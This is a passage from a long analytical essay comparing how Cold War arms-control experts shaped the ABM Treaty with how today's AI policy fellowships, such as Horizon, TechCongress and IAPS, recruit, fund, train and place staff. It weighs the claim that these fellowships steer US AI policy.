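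Cost and technical failure explain very well why the United States stopped building missile defenses. They explain the treaty less well, because a government can cancel a useless weapon without one. National interest is part of the explanation, since each side could gain by restricting the other. But a government has to believe that limiting defenses is to its advantage before it will agree to a limit, and in 1967 Kosygin did not believe this, nor did many American generals. The arms-control experts supplied the argument that a country could be safer with its cities undefended.

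The outside scientists also raised technical doubts with Congress that the Army and Bell Laboratories mostly expressed in private. The National Security Archive credits influential scientists with providing the expertise behind the congressional opposition. Without the scientists, senators might have approved more sites before learning how little Safeguard could do, and Nixon would have had less reason to trade it away.

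The experts' influence on Moscow is harder to establish. Pugwash had been meeting for ten years when Kosygin turned McNamara down. By 1970, after the United States had started to build its own system, Safeguard, the Soviets were readily accepting an American offer to limit each country to one defended site. That timing suggests that Safeguard influenced them more than the seminars had. But in 1964 and 1965, before any American deployment, Soviet journals had published a burst of articles about changing military doctrine. Some Soviet thinking was evidently shifting early, though the articles' dates don't show where the new ideas came from.

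The idea that both countries should restrict defenses probably came from the experts, while politics and engineering explain when they did so and on what terms. Theory alone did not set the terms. American negotiators offered to limit defenses to the two capitals because this matched the Soviet system at Moscow, although the Senate was unwilling to pay for a site at Washington.

### Disarmers and worried neighbors

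Advocates of disarmament lost the argument inside government. The best-known American group, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), wanted a very different kind of peace from the arms controllers but sometimes helped them. In 1969 Schelling told a House committee that the prospects for serious negotiation contrasted sharply with the "fantasy and pretense" about complete disarmament at the start of the decade. To people who still wanted complete disarmament, this remark dismissed their whole aim.

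Arms control was more practical than disarmament because it did not require either government to trust the other or give up its deterrent. It produced treaties after years in which disarmament talks had produced almost none. There is little reason to think that Kennedy or Nixon would have signed a disarmament treaty even if SANE's leaders had attended the Cambridge seminars.

But once officials took stable deterrence as the goal, they debated which weapons were stabilizing and seldom asked why either country needed thousands of them. The 1972 agreements did not restrict missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and both sides added thousands of warheads in the following decade. This was a failure even by the arms controllers' own standard, because one such missile can destroy several enemy missiles, which gives each side a reason to strike first. People who objected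 to the size of the arsenals might have pushed harder for limits on these missiles.

Residents with no strategic theory also influenced the debate. They objected to Sentinel because it would have put nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities. Critics said the bases would become "megaton magnets" that drew Soviet fire. The Nixon administration halted Sentinel in February 1969, which Kissinger said was meant to calm public criticism, and the revised plan moved the sites away from cities. The scientists' testimony received attention partly because voters had already made missile defense controversial.

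Supporters of missile defense thought they were the ones shut out. Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, called the public debate one-sided and estimated that about 90 percent of the scientists who spoke publicly or advised the government part-time on defense opposed the system, though his figure is a partisan's guess. Still, the arms controllers had become the established experts in barely ten years, and their opponents began to organize.

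### Wohlstetter's protégés

Wohlstetter was among those opponents, although the arms controllers had built on his work. By 1969 he was a professor at the University of Chicago and wanted to defend American missile silos because he expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough to destroy them. He shared the arms controllers' premise that vulnerable weapons invite attack. The physicist Herbert York, a former Pentagon research chief, opposed Safeguard in *York Testifies on ABM* (1969), but noted that he and every other witness so far had endorsed the president's aim of keeping the deterrent credible.

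The two sides made different predictions. George Rathjens, a scientist who opposed Safeguard, calculated that about a quarter of the American land-based missiles would survive a heavy Soviet attack in the mid-1970s. Wohlstetter put the figure at about 5 percent. Both used the same kind of calculation but made different assumptions about how much blast a silo could withstand and how well the Soviets could make up for missiles that failed. Analysts trained in a method still have to choose which assumptions to use.

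In the spring of 1969 Wohlstetter, Nitze and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, announced a bipartisan group to support Safeguard, as Time's *Defense* reported. The group became the Committee to Maintain a Prudent Defense Policy and hired three graduate students, Peter Wilson, Paul Wolfowitz and Richard Perle. They drafted material for Senator Henry Jackson, a leading supporter of missile defense. *America's Cold Warrior* describes all three as Wohlstetter's students, but Powerbase's *Committee to Maintain a Prudent Defense Policy* states that Perle came from Princeton.

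After the Senate vote, Wilson went to RAND, Perle joined Jackson's staff, and Wolfowitz went to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In this very small training pipeline, a few senior figures selected people, who worked on one cause for some months and then took jobs in useful places. It put a supporter of missile defense into the agency that the arms controllers' success had created. Wolfowitz was deputy secretary of defense when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, but President George W. Bush had campaigned on missile defense, so crediting the withdrawal to Wolfowitz's training would be a mistake.

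### Team B

In 1976 critics of the government's intelligence estimates got a chance to write their own. Fandom's *Team B* traces the idea to a 1974 article in which Wohlstetter accused the CIA of systematically underestimating how many missiles the Soviets would deploy. A presidential advisory board shared the complaint and asked for an experiment in which outsiders would examine the same secret data as the government's analysts. The previous CIA director had resisted, but the new one, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

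Three outside panels took part. The one on Soviet objectives, led by Pipes, a Harvard specialist in Russian history, became known as Team B. Wolfowitz attended its first meeting, where Pipes said he hoped to recruit Nitze, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). The panel argued that Moscow was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war and that American analysts had missed this by studying each Soviet weapon in isolation.

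Nitze had long made the related criticism that analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about war as Americans did. This seriously challenged the arms controllers, whose theory worked best if both sides reasoned alike. According to the biography, Nitze seldom considered whether the Soviets were seeking an advantage just as the Americans were.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) evaluated the process but did not decide who was right about the Soviets. The committee thought outside review was a good idea and found that the two technical panels had worked well, with real give-and-take. But the panel on Soviet objectives represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", so its makeup had determined the result in advance. The government's analysts held a wide range of views,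 yet the exercise cast them all as doves. Their agencies also sent junior specialists to debate famous opponents. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the experiment camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate more pessimistic.

Some of Team B's forecasts proved inaccurate. It expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but POGO's *It's Time to Bench Team B* puts the actual number at 235. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Podvig argues that even if the Soviets could in theory have destroyed most American land-based missiles, the outcome of an attack was so uncertain that this ability would probably have brought them no political gain. The panel still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report, maintains that some of the faults the panel found still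 distort American assessments.

Team B widened the debate by giving officials a view they had heard too little of, but its organizers could have done so without choosing every member from one side. The Senate committee recommended that future outside panels be "broadly representative in character". That is also a reasonable standard for choosing a fellowship's speakers and interviewers.

### Fellowships for the next generation

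The founders of arms control had no training in the subject because they invented it. By the 1980s, foundations were paying to educate their successors. With money from the MacArthur Foundation, the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) awarded fellowships in peace and security to doctoral students and recent PhDs, and encouraged them to study a discipline outside their own. The Scoville fellowship, founded in 1987, pays recent college graduates to spend several months at a Washington organization that works on peace and security. It is named after Herbert Scoville, a former assistant director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Stanton Foundation's nuclear security fellowships, which began around 2010, support researchers at universities and think tanks, including RAND.

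The SSRC-MacArthur and Stanton awards mostly pay for research, while Scoville fellows learn how Washington works from the staff of an advocacy group or think tank. These programs differ from Dana's year in a senator's office because the host is usually outside government and any influence a fellow has on officials comes later.

Graduates of these programs have reached influential positions with differing views. Daryl Kimball, a former Scoville fellow, led the Arms Control Association for more than two decades and argued for smaller arsenals. Vipin Narang, a political scientist and former Stanton fellow, helped run nuclear policy at the Pentagon under President Biden and said in 2024 that the department was exploring ways to deploy more warheads. Two careers are little evidence of how the programs affect fellows' views, and nobody appears to have compared fellows with applicants who narrowly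 missed selection.

There is some evidence that the wider network was useful. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, studied cooperation between American and Russian nuclear laboratories after the Soviet collapse. Contacts made during the Cold War were among the main reasons the cooperation succeeded early on, because the scientists already knew whom to call when both governments were in confusion. The network's influence faded as the Russian scientists lost their funding and bureaucratic interests deepened its divisions.

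### Maas on military AI

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, draws three lessons from nuclear history. Shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions adopt them. Organized epistemic communities can help bring about arms control. Complex systems have accidents that nobody can fully prevent, so promises of "meaningful human control" over AI weapons offer less protection than they seem to. Maas also acknowledges important differences between nuclear weapons and military AI.

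The lesson about experts is sound but limited. Arms controllers turned an unfamiliar idea into the basis for a treaty, and they had a specific proposal ready when the governments wanted one. But the proposal concerned launchers and huge radars, which each country could count from satellites. Someone can copy an AI model onto another computer, and a drone may look the same whether a person or a program chooses its targets. A community of experts on military AI would have to find limits that a suspicious government could check. Wiesner and Schelling had to do this for only two countries and a few large pieces of equipment.

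## Who trains and places AI policy staff today

People enter AI policy through many small programs, and some go through two or three. None of these programs resembles the Chicago agreement, which sent one Chilean university's students to one American department. Placement programs pay people to work full time in a government office or think tank. Research fellowships pay them to write under a mentor for a few months, and part-time courses fit around an existing job.

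The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the best-known placement program for AI. Its first two cohorts had 15 and 20 fellows, according to a recruitment notice, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*. By January 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing its largest cohort so far, of 35, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). TechCongress is older and works only with Congress. Khan (2026), in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, counts nearly 140 technologists placed since 2015.

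Horizon has two newer programs. In summer 2026 it recruited for the first, an AI Rapid Response Fellowship that sends experienced people to executive branch offices working on AI security. Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026) lists salaries starting at $170,000, or $250,000 for senior fellows. The second, the Career Accelerator, is part-time and remote, and offers mentoring and grants of up to $100,000. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) recommends it to professionals who need money and contacts while they change careers, academics who want a policy project, and policy staff who have recently become interested in AI.

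The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, offers a research fellowship with three months of full-time work on a mentored project, in Washington or remotely, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026). IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows.

| Program | Length | Latest cohort | Where participants work | Known funding | Stated aim |
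|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | 6 or 12 months, with a possible second term | 35 (2026) | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | Good Ventures and other private donors | Start technology experts on public service careers |
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship | Not announced | Not announced | Executive branch | Horizon | Relieve a shortage of AI security expertise |
| Career Accelerator | September to May, part-time | 60+ in two pilot cohorts | Remote, alongside other work | Horizon | Help people at any career stage enter AI policy |
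| TechCongress | About a year | 15 placed (2026) | Congress | Donors include Horizon | Give Congress technical expertise |
| IAPS AI Policy Fellowship | 3 months | 28 (2026) | Own research project | Donors include Open Philanthropy | Build practical AI policy skills |

The programs in the table are connected. Three of the five belong to Horizon, which also funds others. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from charity records, lists $240,000 to TechCongress, $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The last two have also placed fellows in government.

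### From application to placement at Horizon

Applications for Horizon's 2027 cohort closed on August 30, 2026, according to the call reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The selection process included written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November.

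Applicants need no policy experience. They do better if they show expertise in a technology, which may come from a job, coursework, research, policy writing or "deep self-study". Dana's fraud-detection software would count, and so would a year of evenings spent reading about AI risk. Accepting self-study opens the fellowship to people without a relevant degree. It probably also favors people who already care enough about AI policy to study it unpaid, many of whom will have learned it from the same few newsletters and online courses.

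From January to March, Dana would keep her bank job and train remotely for about ten weeks. She would learn how the federal government works and practice writing memos and analyzing policy. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet dozens of technology policy experts.

Horizon fellows look for a host in April and May. They decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most receive several offers. Offices often want a fellow for reasons that have little to do with the candidate. In Shorr's 2018 evaluation of TechCongress, seven out of ten sampled offices decided to take a fellow mainly because of the member's committee assignments.

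Dana would start in the summer. Horizon would pay her $130,000, based on her experience, plus a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits and up to $6,000 for training and moving costs. Her host would direct all her work and pay nothing.

Fellows' assignments vary. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another, a data scientist, who studied them at the Commerce Department as a way to reduce risks from AI combined with biology. Both then got offers to stay in government. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, mentions fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and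 another who helped run the government's free Covid test program.

More than 90 percent of Horizon's alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. TechCongress reports that 35 of its alumni, roughly a quarter of those it has placed, have become congressional staff. Horizon's figure includes every policy employer, while TechCongress's counts only Congress. Neither figure shows how many alumni would have found such jobs anyway. Founders Pledge, a donor adviser, interviewed several fellows for *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. All of them felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge still thought it too early to judge the program's effect on careers. It does not report interviewing any applicants Horizon turned down, who are best placed to give a different answer.

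### Who pays for Horizon

Horizon began as a project of its first donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Around 2019 Zwetsloot was hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new Georgetown think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. He found that technical experts with no policy background were risky to hire, and there were few programs he could send them to. Open Philanthropy agreed to try out a fellowship, spent almost $3 million on the 2022 class, and then gave Horizon grants to set up as a separate nonprofit.

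Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles American tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest was $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Adding $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gives $11,937,990, exactly the revenue Horizon reported for 2022. Grantable dates the Good Ventures grant to 2023, but the match suggests that Horizon counted it in 2022 and that the couple supplied nearly all of its starting money.

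The later money is harder to trace. About $17.7 million of the total came through organizations such as the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. These manage *donor-advised funds*, in which a person gives money to the organization and then recommends where it should go. The public filing names only the organization. The National Philanthropic Trust recorded the purpose of its $7.5 million grant as "health". The Chronicle names the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as a supporter, but no grant appears under that name, perhaps because it came through one of these funds. (The $30.1 million may also count some money twice. The Silicon Valley foundation's $6.5 million, dated 2022, does not fit into the revenue Horizon reported for that year or the next.)

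Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum. Its filings aren't enough to check this, because they don't identify the people behind more than half the money. The filings do show that Horizon has some room to refuse a donor. According to Grantable, it spent $5.2 million in 2024 and ended the year with $20 million in assets, enough for almost four years at that rate, though its cohorts have grown since.

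### What Horizon's neutrality covers

Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it does "not take or advance particular policy positions". It doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and it lets hosts direct fellows' work. Its policy is to refuse money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. In 2023, Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, were leading the Senate's work on AI with the majority leader. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Horizon's fellows also disagree in public, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

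These commitments all concern policy positions, but a program can be neutral on those and still choose which problems deserve staff. The Rapid Response Fellowship is the clearest case. In its call for applicants, Horizon describes a government short of people who understand the security implications of the newest models, and seeks expertise in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, intelligence analysis, AI evaluations and policy toward China. These are the skills that the catastrophic-risk and competition framings require. The list is open-ended, so an expert on discriminatory hiring software could apply, but none of the listed areas is aimed at such experts. Horizon could fairly answer that agencies asked for these skills, in which case the government chose the framing and Horizon is helping to supply the staff for it.

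The regular fellowship has a wider scope, though it still concentrates on AI and biotechnology. Someone might pair those fields because they think AI may help terrorists make a pathogen, or because they think both will make America richer. Horizon's description mentions benefits as well as risks, so the choice of fields is weak evidence of a framing.

Zwetsloot's advice to newcomers suggests that hosts don't decide everything. In podcast excerpts published in May 2026 by *Launchpad*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's newsletter, he described people who come to Washington expecting someone to assign them tasks. They can spend two years responding to requests without changing anything, he argued, and need a push to ask "what is the thing you want to be different two years from now?" Horizon does not supply the answer, but a fellow who takes this advice will arrive at a busy office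 with a goal of her own, and the office may have nobody else who knows enough to question it.

### TechCongress and the civic technology tradition

TechCongress comes from *civic technology*, a movement to improve government with modern software and the people who build it. In its early years, it sought fellows with science and engineering degrees. It now also recruits specialists in digital benefits, clean energy and government research funding, so AI is one of many subjects its fellows know. Past fellows include a journalist and a geneticist.

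*Where They're Serving* (2026) describes the work of all 15 fellows TechCongress placed this year, and nine of the descriptions mention AI. TechCongress aims for an equal split between the parties. Eight fellows went to Democrats, six went to Republicans, and one works for the House Appropriations Committee, with no party given. The parties differ more in the subjects their fellows cover than in the number of fellows they received. All six fellows who work on privacy or surveillance are with Democrats. The only fellow assigned export controls works for the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the only one working on AI for national security works for Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican. None of the descriptions mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control.

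All these fellows took the same three-week orientation, so it can't explain why their subjects differ. The differences come partly from their hosts' politics and committees, and more from the fellows' own interests. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists export controls and competition with China among the interests of Alexander Koch, who went to Foreign Affairs. It lists data privacy and scams among those of Matthew McMillan, who now works on consumer protection for Representative Lori Trahan. Matching places fellows in offices that welcome the concerns they already have. A fellow like McMillan may therefore help a Democratic office pursue the present-harms framing more skillfully without introducing a new one.

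Two other programs are closer to AI ethics. A Stanford fellowship in technology ethics and policy trains graduate students to navigate Washington, then places them in federal offices and think tanks for ten weeks in the summer, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology and democracy, pays fellows to write reporting and commentary, though aides might not read it. It chose nine fellows from more than 800 applicants for its *Fellowship Program 2025*. If the present-harms camp sends its people to programs like this one while others fund staff in Senate offices, its arguments will more often reach policymakers from outside their offices.

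### What the courses teach

The TechCongress orientation hardly covers problems with AI. According to a week-by-week account (TechCongress, 2026), fellows began by mapping the groups that try to influence Congress, then learned how committees divide up their work and how a bill becomes law. In the second week they studied memos, letters and hearings. They spent the last few days preparing for interviews, ending with a reception where they met offices that wanted a fellow. Most of the teachers were former fellows.

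The examples could introduce a point of view. Two former fellows presented legislation they had worked on, one bill about algorithmic accountability and the other about national data privacy. Both subjects belong to the present-harms framing, and a newcomer could take them as typical of technology policy. One speaker had served with the Democratic senator Ron Wyden and the other with a House committee under the Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers, so the pair was balanced by party, but nobody presented a bill on chip exports or dangerous AI models. Two sessions in three weeks probably have a small effect, and offices working on export controls and national security were among those looking for fellows at the reception.

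Horizon's training is similar. Its published outline lists skills and institutions but no readings, so an outsider cannot tell which framing gets the most time or which critics fellows read. Zwetsloot has described one lesson, a chart of four stages that run from not knowing what one doesn't know to being competent without thinking about it. He considers the second stage, in which people know where their gaps are, neglected. He quotes a colleague, once a fellow in Congress, who thought a staffer's job was to "mobilize expertise", not to be the expert. If fellows work this way, the curriculum may influence them less than the contacts they make during their weekend in Washington.

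BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit, teaches AI policy in part-time online courses. The 2023 edition of its governance course introduced machine learning in the first week and potential catastrophic risks in the second, then covered regulation, non-proliferation and international agreements. This order leads students to judge each policy by whether it would prevent a disaster. If the course opened with an AI-related wrongful arrest instead, the same policies would look different, and some would seem irrelevant.

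| Program | What comes first | Framing in the main examples |
|---|---|---|
| TechCongress orientation, 2026 | Congress and the groups around it | Present harms |
| Horizon training, 2027 outline | Federal institutions and policy skills | Not published |
| BlueDot governance course, 2023 | How machine learning works | Catastrophic risk |

The comparison is a little unfair to BlueDot because a course about AI governance has to cover what AI might do, while an orientation to Congress can leave that to the host office. BlueDot also publishes what it teaches, which makes it easier to criticize than programs that don't.

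### Research fellowships and the overlap between programs

Organizations that run research fellowships are often open about the problem they want to solve. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* records a grant of £1,876,458 from Open Philanthropy to ERA, an organization in Cambridge, England, for a conference and two research fellowships on reducing risks from advanced AI. Applicants to a program like this know its starting framing. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford and is now an independent group in London, runs three-month fellowships on a broader range of questions about advanced AI.

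At least five of the 28 fellows in the IAPS cohort had already taken part in another fellowship, research program or seminar on AI safety or governance. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat, had just finished a winter fellowship at GovAI. Severin Field and Kristina Kempkey had been through MATS, a research training program in AI safety. If these fellows were surveyed at the end of the IAPS summer, their answers would reflect the combined effect of several programs, as well as the views they started with.

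The fellows' backgrounds vary, though. Michael Endrias had worked at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a civil liberties group, and David Veldran at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Gabriela Ramos led UNESCO's work on a global agreement about AI ethics that 194 countries adopted. A summer at a think tank seems unlikely to change how she defines the problem, though she might influence how the younger fellows see it.

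Open Philanthropy has also supported IAPS. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* mentions a grant of $828,049 for salaries and other costs, including researcher development. A person could therefore take two research fellowships and then a Horizon placement, all partly funded by the same donor.

### Programs on the right and from industry

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center technology think tank, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship and also works with Horizon. In August 2026 the two organizations held a three-day workshop in Washington for people considering careers in AI policy. The workshop recruits for programs with different politics. Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) notes that many earlier participants went on to the conservative fellowship, the Horizon Fellowship or the Career Accelerator.

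Neil Chilson, a speaker at the workshop, leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation. In an interview with Zwetsloot for *Launchpad*, Chilson argued that technologists in policy don't represent technologists as a whole. He said that engineers who were optimistic about technology went into business, where the money was, while pessimists went into policy, and that the left had invested more in training people at universities. If so, much of the selection happens before any fellowship receives an application. Chilson offered no figures. He thought that Horizon reduced a related problem, which is that engineers tend to assume laws execute themselves like code.

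Chilson's remedy for that habit illustrates how the innovation framing is taught. His institute built a website that takes the text of an AI bill, invents characters who might exploit it, such as an attorney general who wants to be president, and describes how each could use or abuse the law. A newcomer who practices with it will learn to ask what could go wrong with a regulation before asking what could go wrong with the technology. Like BlueDot's second week, the exercise is useful whatever one thinks about AI.

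In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia also helped pay for AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in the Senate. Tech companies also unintentionally train future policy staff. This year's TechCongress fellows include former employees of Meta, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft's GitHub, and several went to offices that want to regulate such firms. Zwetsloot similarly said in 2023 that some fellows from AI companies were quite critical of those companies.

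### Britain, the European Union and officials elsewhere

Britain supplies other countries with trained people as well as courses. The IAPS cohort includes Ben Carroll, who works on national security at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Tom Steer, a former official who advised that institute on testing models for misuse. Both had years of government experience before joining this American program. When participants already hold government posts, as the judges at the Manne institute did, a program can have little effect on their placement.

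The Talos Fellowship, which is similar in design to Horizon's, teaches Europeans online, brings them together in Brussels, and places some of them in think tanks for several months. Think tank placements matter more in Brussels than in Washington because the European Commission hires most permanent officials through competitive examinations, and an outside group cannot simply fund a fellow in a commissioner's office as Horizon can in a senator's. Nicoleta Kyosovska, an IAPS fellow, works at the Centre for European Policy Studies, the kind of institution Talos fellows hope to join.

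Programs for officials in Asia and Africa tend to treat exclusion from AI as the main danger. This is closest to the innovation framing, except that the obstacles are poverty and foreign control of the hardware instead of regulation. In September 2024 the Chinese government held a workshop on AI capacity-building in Shanghai for representatives of dozens of countries, many of them developing. It followed a United Nations resolution, sponsored by China, on closing the gap between countries with and without AI. An official from Zambia who attended both this workshop and a BlueDot course would have heard two accounts of AI with little in common.

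### What the programs could publish

Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether these programs change fellows' views about AI or select people who already hold those views. Horizon, TechCongress and IAPS publish names, biographies and host offices, but not what applicants believed about AI before they applied or what became of the people they rejected.

The programs probably hold much of this information already. Horizon has advertised for someone to survey fellows, mentors and hiring managers. TechCongress has each applicant write a policy memo, and Horizon gives its finalists a work test. With the applicants' permission, a researcher could remove the names, sort these texts by framing, and compare admitted and rejected applicants before training began. Both groups could write another memo a year later.

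The method would have worked better a few years ago. Khan, who manages recruitment for TechCongress, has noticed applicants using AI models to write large parts of their essays. Khan points out that everyone has access to the same models, which draw on the same sources. Some of the framings in memos from 2026 would therefore come from the model rather than the applicant.

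## The argument that AI fellowships steer policy, premise by premise

The AI programs have not published what their fellows believed before and after the fellowship, so critics argue mainly from grants, job titles and dates. Reporters gathered most of this evidence. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through the Horizon Institute. It quoted AI ethics researchers who feared that this network would draw Congress's attention away from present harms. About two years later the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reported that Horizon fellows had sometimes worked on policies that effective altruists favor, particularly limits on chip exports to China.

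Both articles suggest more than they assert. Spelled out, the argument that fellowships steer policy has five premises:

1. The people who fund a fellowship favor a particular framing of AI.
2. The program selects people who hold that framing, or teaches it to them.
3. Fellows go to posts where they have some discretion.
4. They act differently there from whoever would otherwise have done the work.
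5. Policy changes as a result.

A reporter can check much of the first three from public records. The last two require knowing what would have happened without the fellow.

### What the funders want

Open Philanthropy's grants show its interest in catastrophic risk. Politico reports that in spring 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million to study "potential risks from advanced AI" and another $10 million for biosecurity research. It had already given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which then organized a public letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". Open Philanthropy also gave $97 million, in two grants, to the Georgetown think tank where Horizon's director used to work.

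Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it also funds many people in AI policy "who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". A funder who expects AI to become dangerous might also pay for fellows regardless of which framing they prefer, because it thinks a government with more technical staff will cope better.

That motive is plausible, but it does not refute the premise. Horizon's first funder favored the catastrophic-risk framing and said so openly. The premise is weaker for later years, because Horizon has gained donors whom its public filings do not identify. It also doesn't automatically apply to TechCongress, which was placing technologists in Congress years before Horizon existed.

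### Whether the programs select for a framing or teach it

Politico found an Open Philanthropy document about the fellowship, last updated in August 2022, when Horizon's founders were still running the program as consultants to Open Philanthropy. According to the document, the program would consider people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-run effects of technology. It also said the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". Horizon's page about the program no longer has this language.

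Both critics and defenders can cite that document. Saying the program will "consider" people with an interest is weaker than saying it prefers them. But the wording could have changed who applied by suggesting who would fit in, even if no interviewer asked about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, and Levine both said that nobody screens applicants for belief in long-term risks. Levine added that even in the first year, Open Philanthropy had no "active role" in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

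The Examiner points to personal ties between Horizon and the Georgetown think tank. Two of Horizon's leaders came from the think tank, and its founder, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Such ties probably influence who hears about a program and whose recommendation counts, but they don't show what fellows are assigned to read. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows they had met socially held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and that some were skeptical of both. Because that source is anonymous and friendly to the program, the essays that some fellows have published against apocalyptic arguments are better evidence that fellows' views vary.

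Some selection is likely, especially in the first cohort, but its size is unknown. There is almost no evidence either way about teaching, because Horizon does not publish its readings.

### Access and discretion

Besides the fellows working for the three senators leading the Senate's work on AI in 2023, Politico found current or former Horizon fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Photographs show at least two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues".

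The host offices described more modest roles for their fellows. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said the office's fellow always worked under senior staff. Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said the office's fellow specialized in biosecurity and had "limited involvement" in AI. A Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

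A senator's office is unlikely to say that someone paid by an outside organization writes its policy, so the general assurances are weak evidence. Young's office and the Commerce Committee gave more useful answers because they specified what the fellow worked on. Their answers also show why a list of placements exaggerates reach, since at least one Horizon fellow in those offices was not an AI adviser.

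Fellows gain more discretion when an office hires them permanently. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) lists the new jobs of the program's former fellows. One became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, with a portfolio that includes AI, export controls and data center permits. Another, Rahul Hebbar, joined the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on export controls for emerging technology. A staff member with a portfolio usually sees a new issue first and decides what the boss hears about it.

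Fellows reach relevant offices, and some later hold posts with real discretion. But nobody outside the office knows how much discretion most fellows have during the fellowship year.

### The GAIN AI Act

The most specific accusation concerns the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. The bill would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, chipmakers could still have exported chips that no American customer wanted, provided they had not offered foreign buyers a better price. Gregory Allen, an analyst quoted in the article, argued that demand so exceeded supply that every chip sold to China would mean one fewer for customers elsewhere.

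Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the bill. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and the Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The office did not respond.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Banks's office hosted a Horizon fellow | Documented |
| During the fellowship, the office wrote letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia and China | Documented |
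| The fellow worked on those letters | Inferred from the dates |
| The fellow proposed or drafted the GAIN AI Act | Inferred; the office gave no answer |
| Without the fellow, the office would not have written the bill | Inferred, with no direct evidence |

The inference is plausible, because a small office with a technology specialist will probably ask that person about a bill on AI chips. But an office's silence doesn't prove anything, since offices often decline to discuss their staff.

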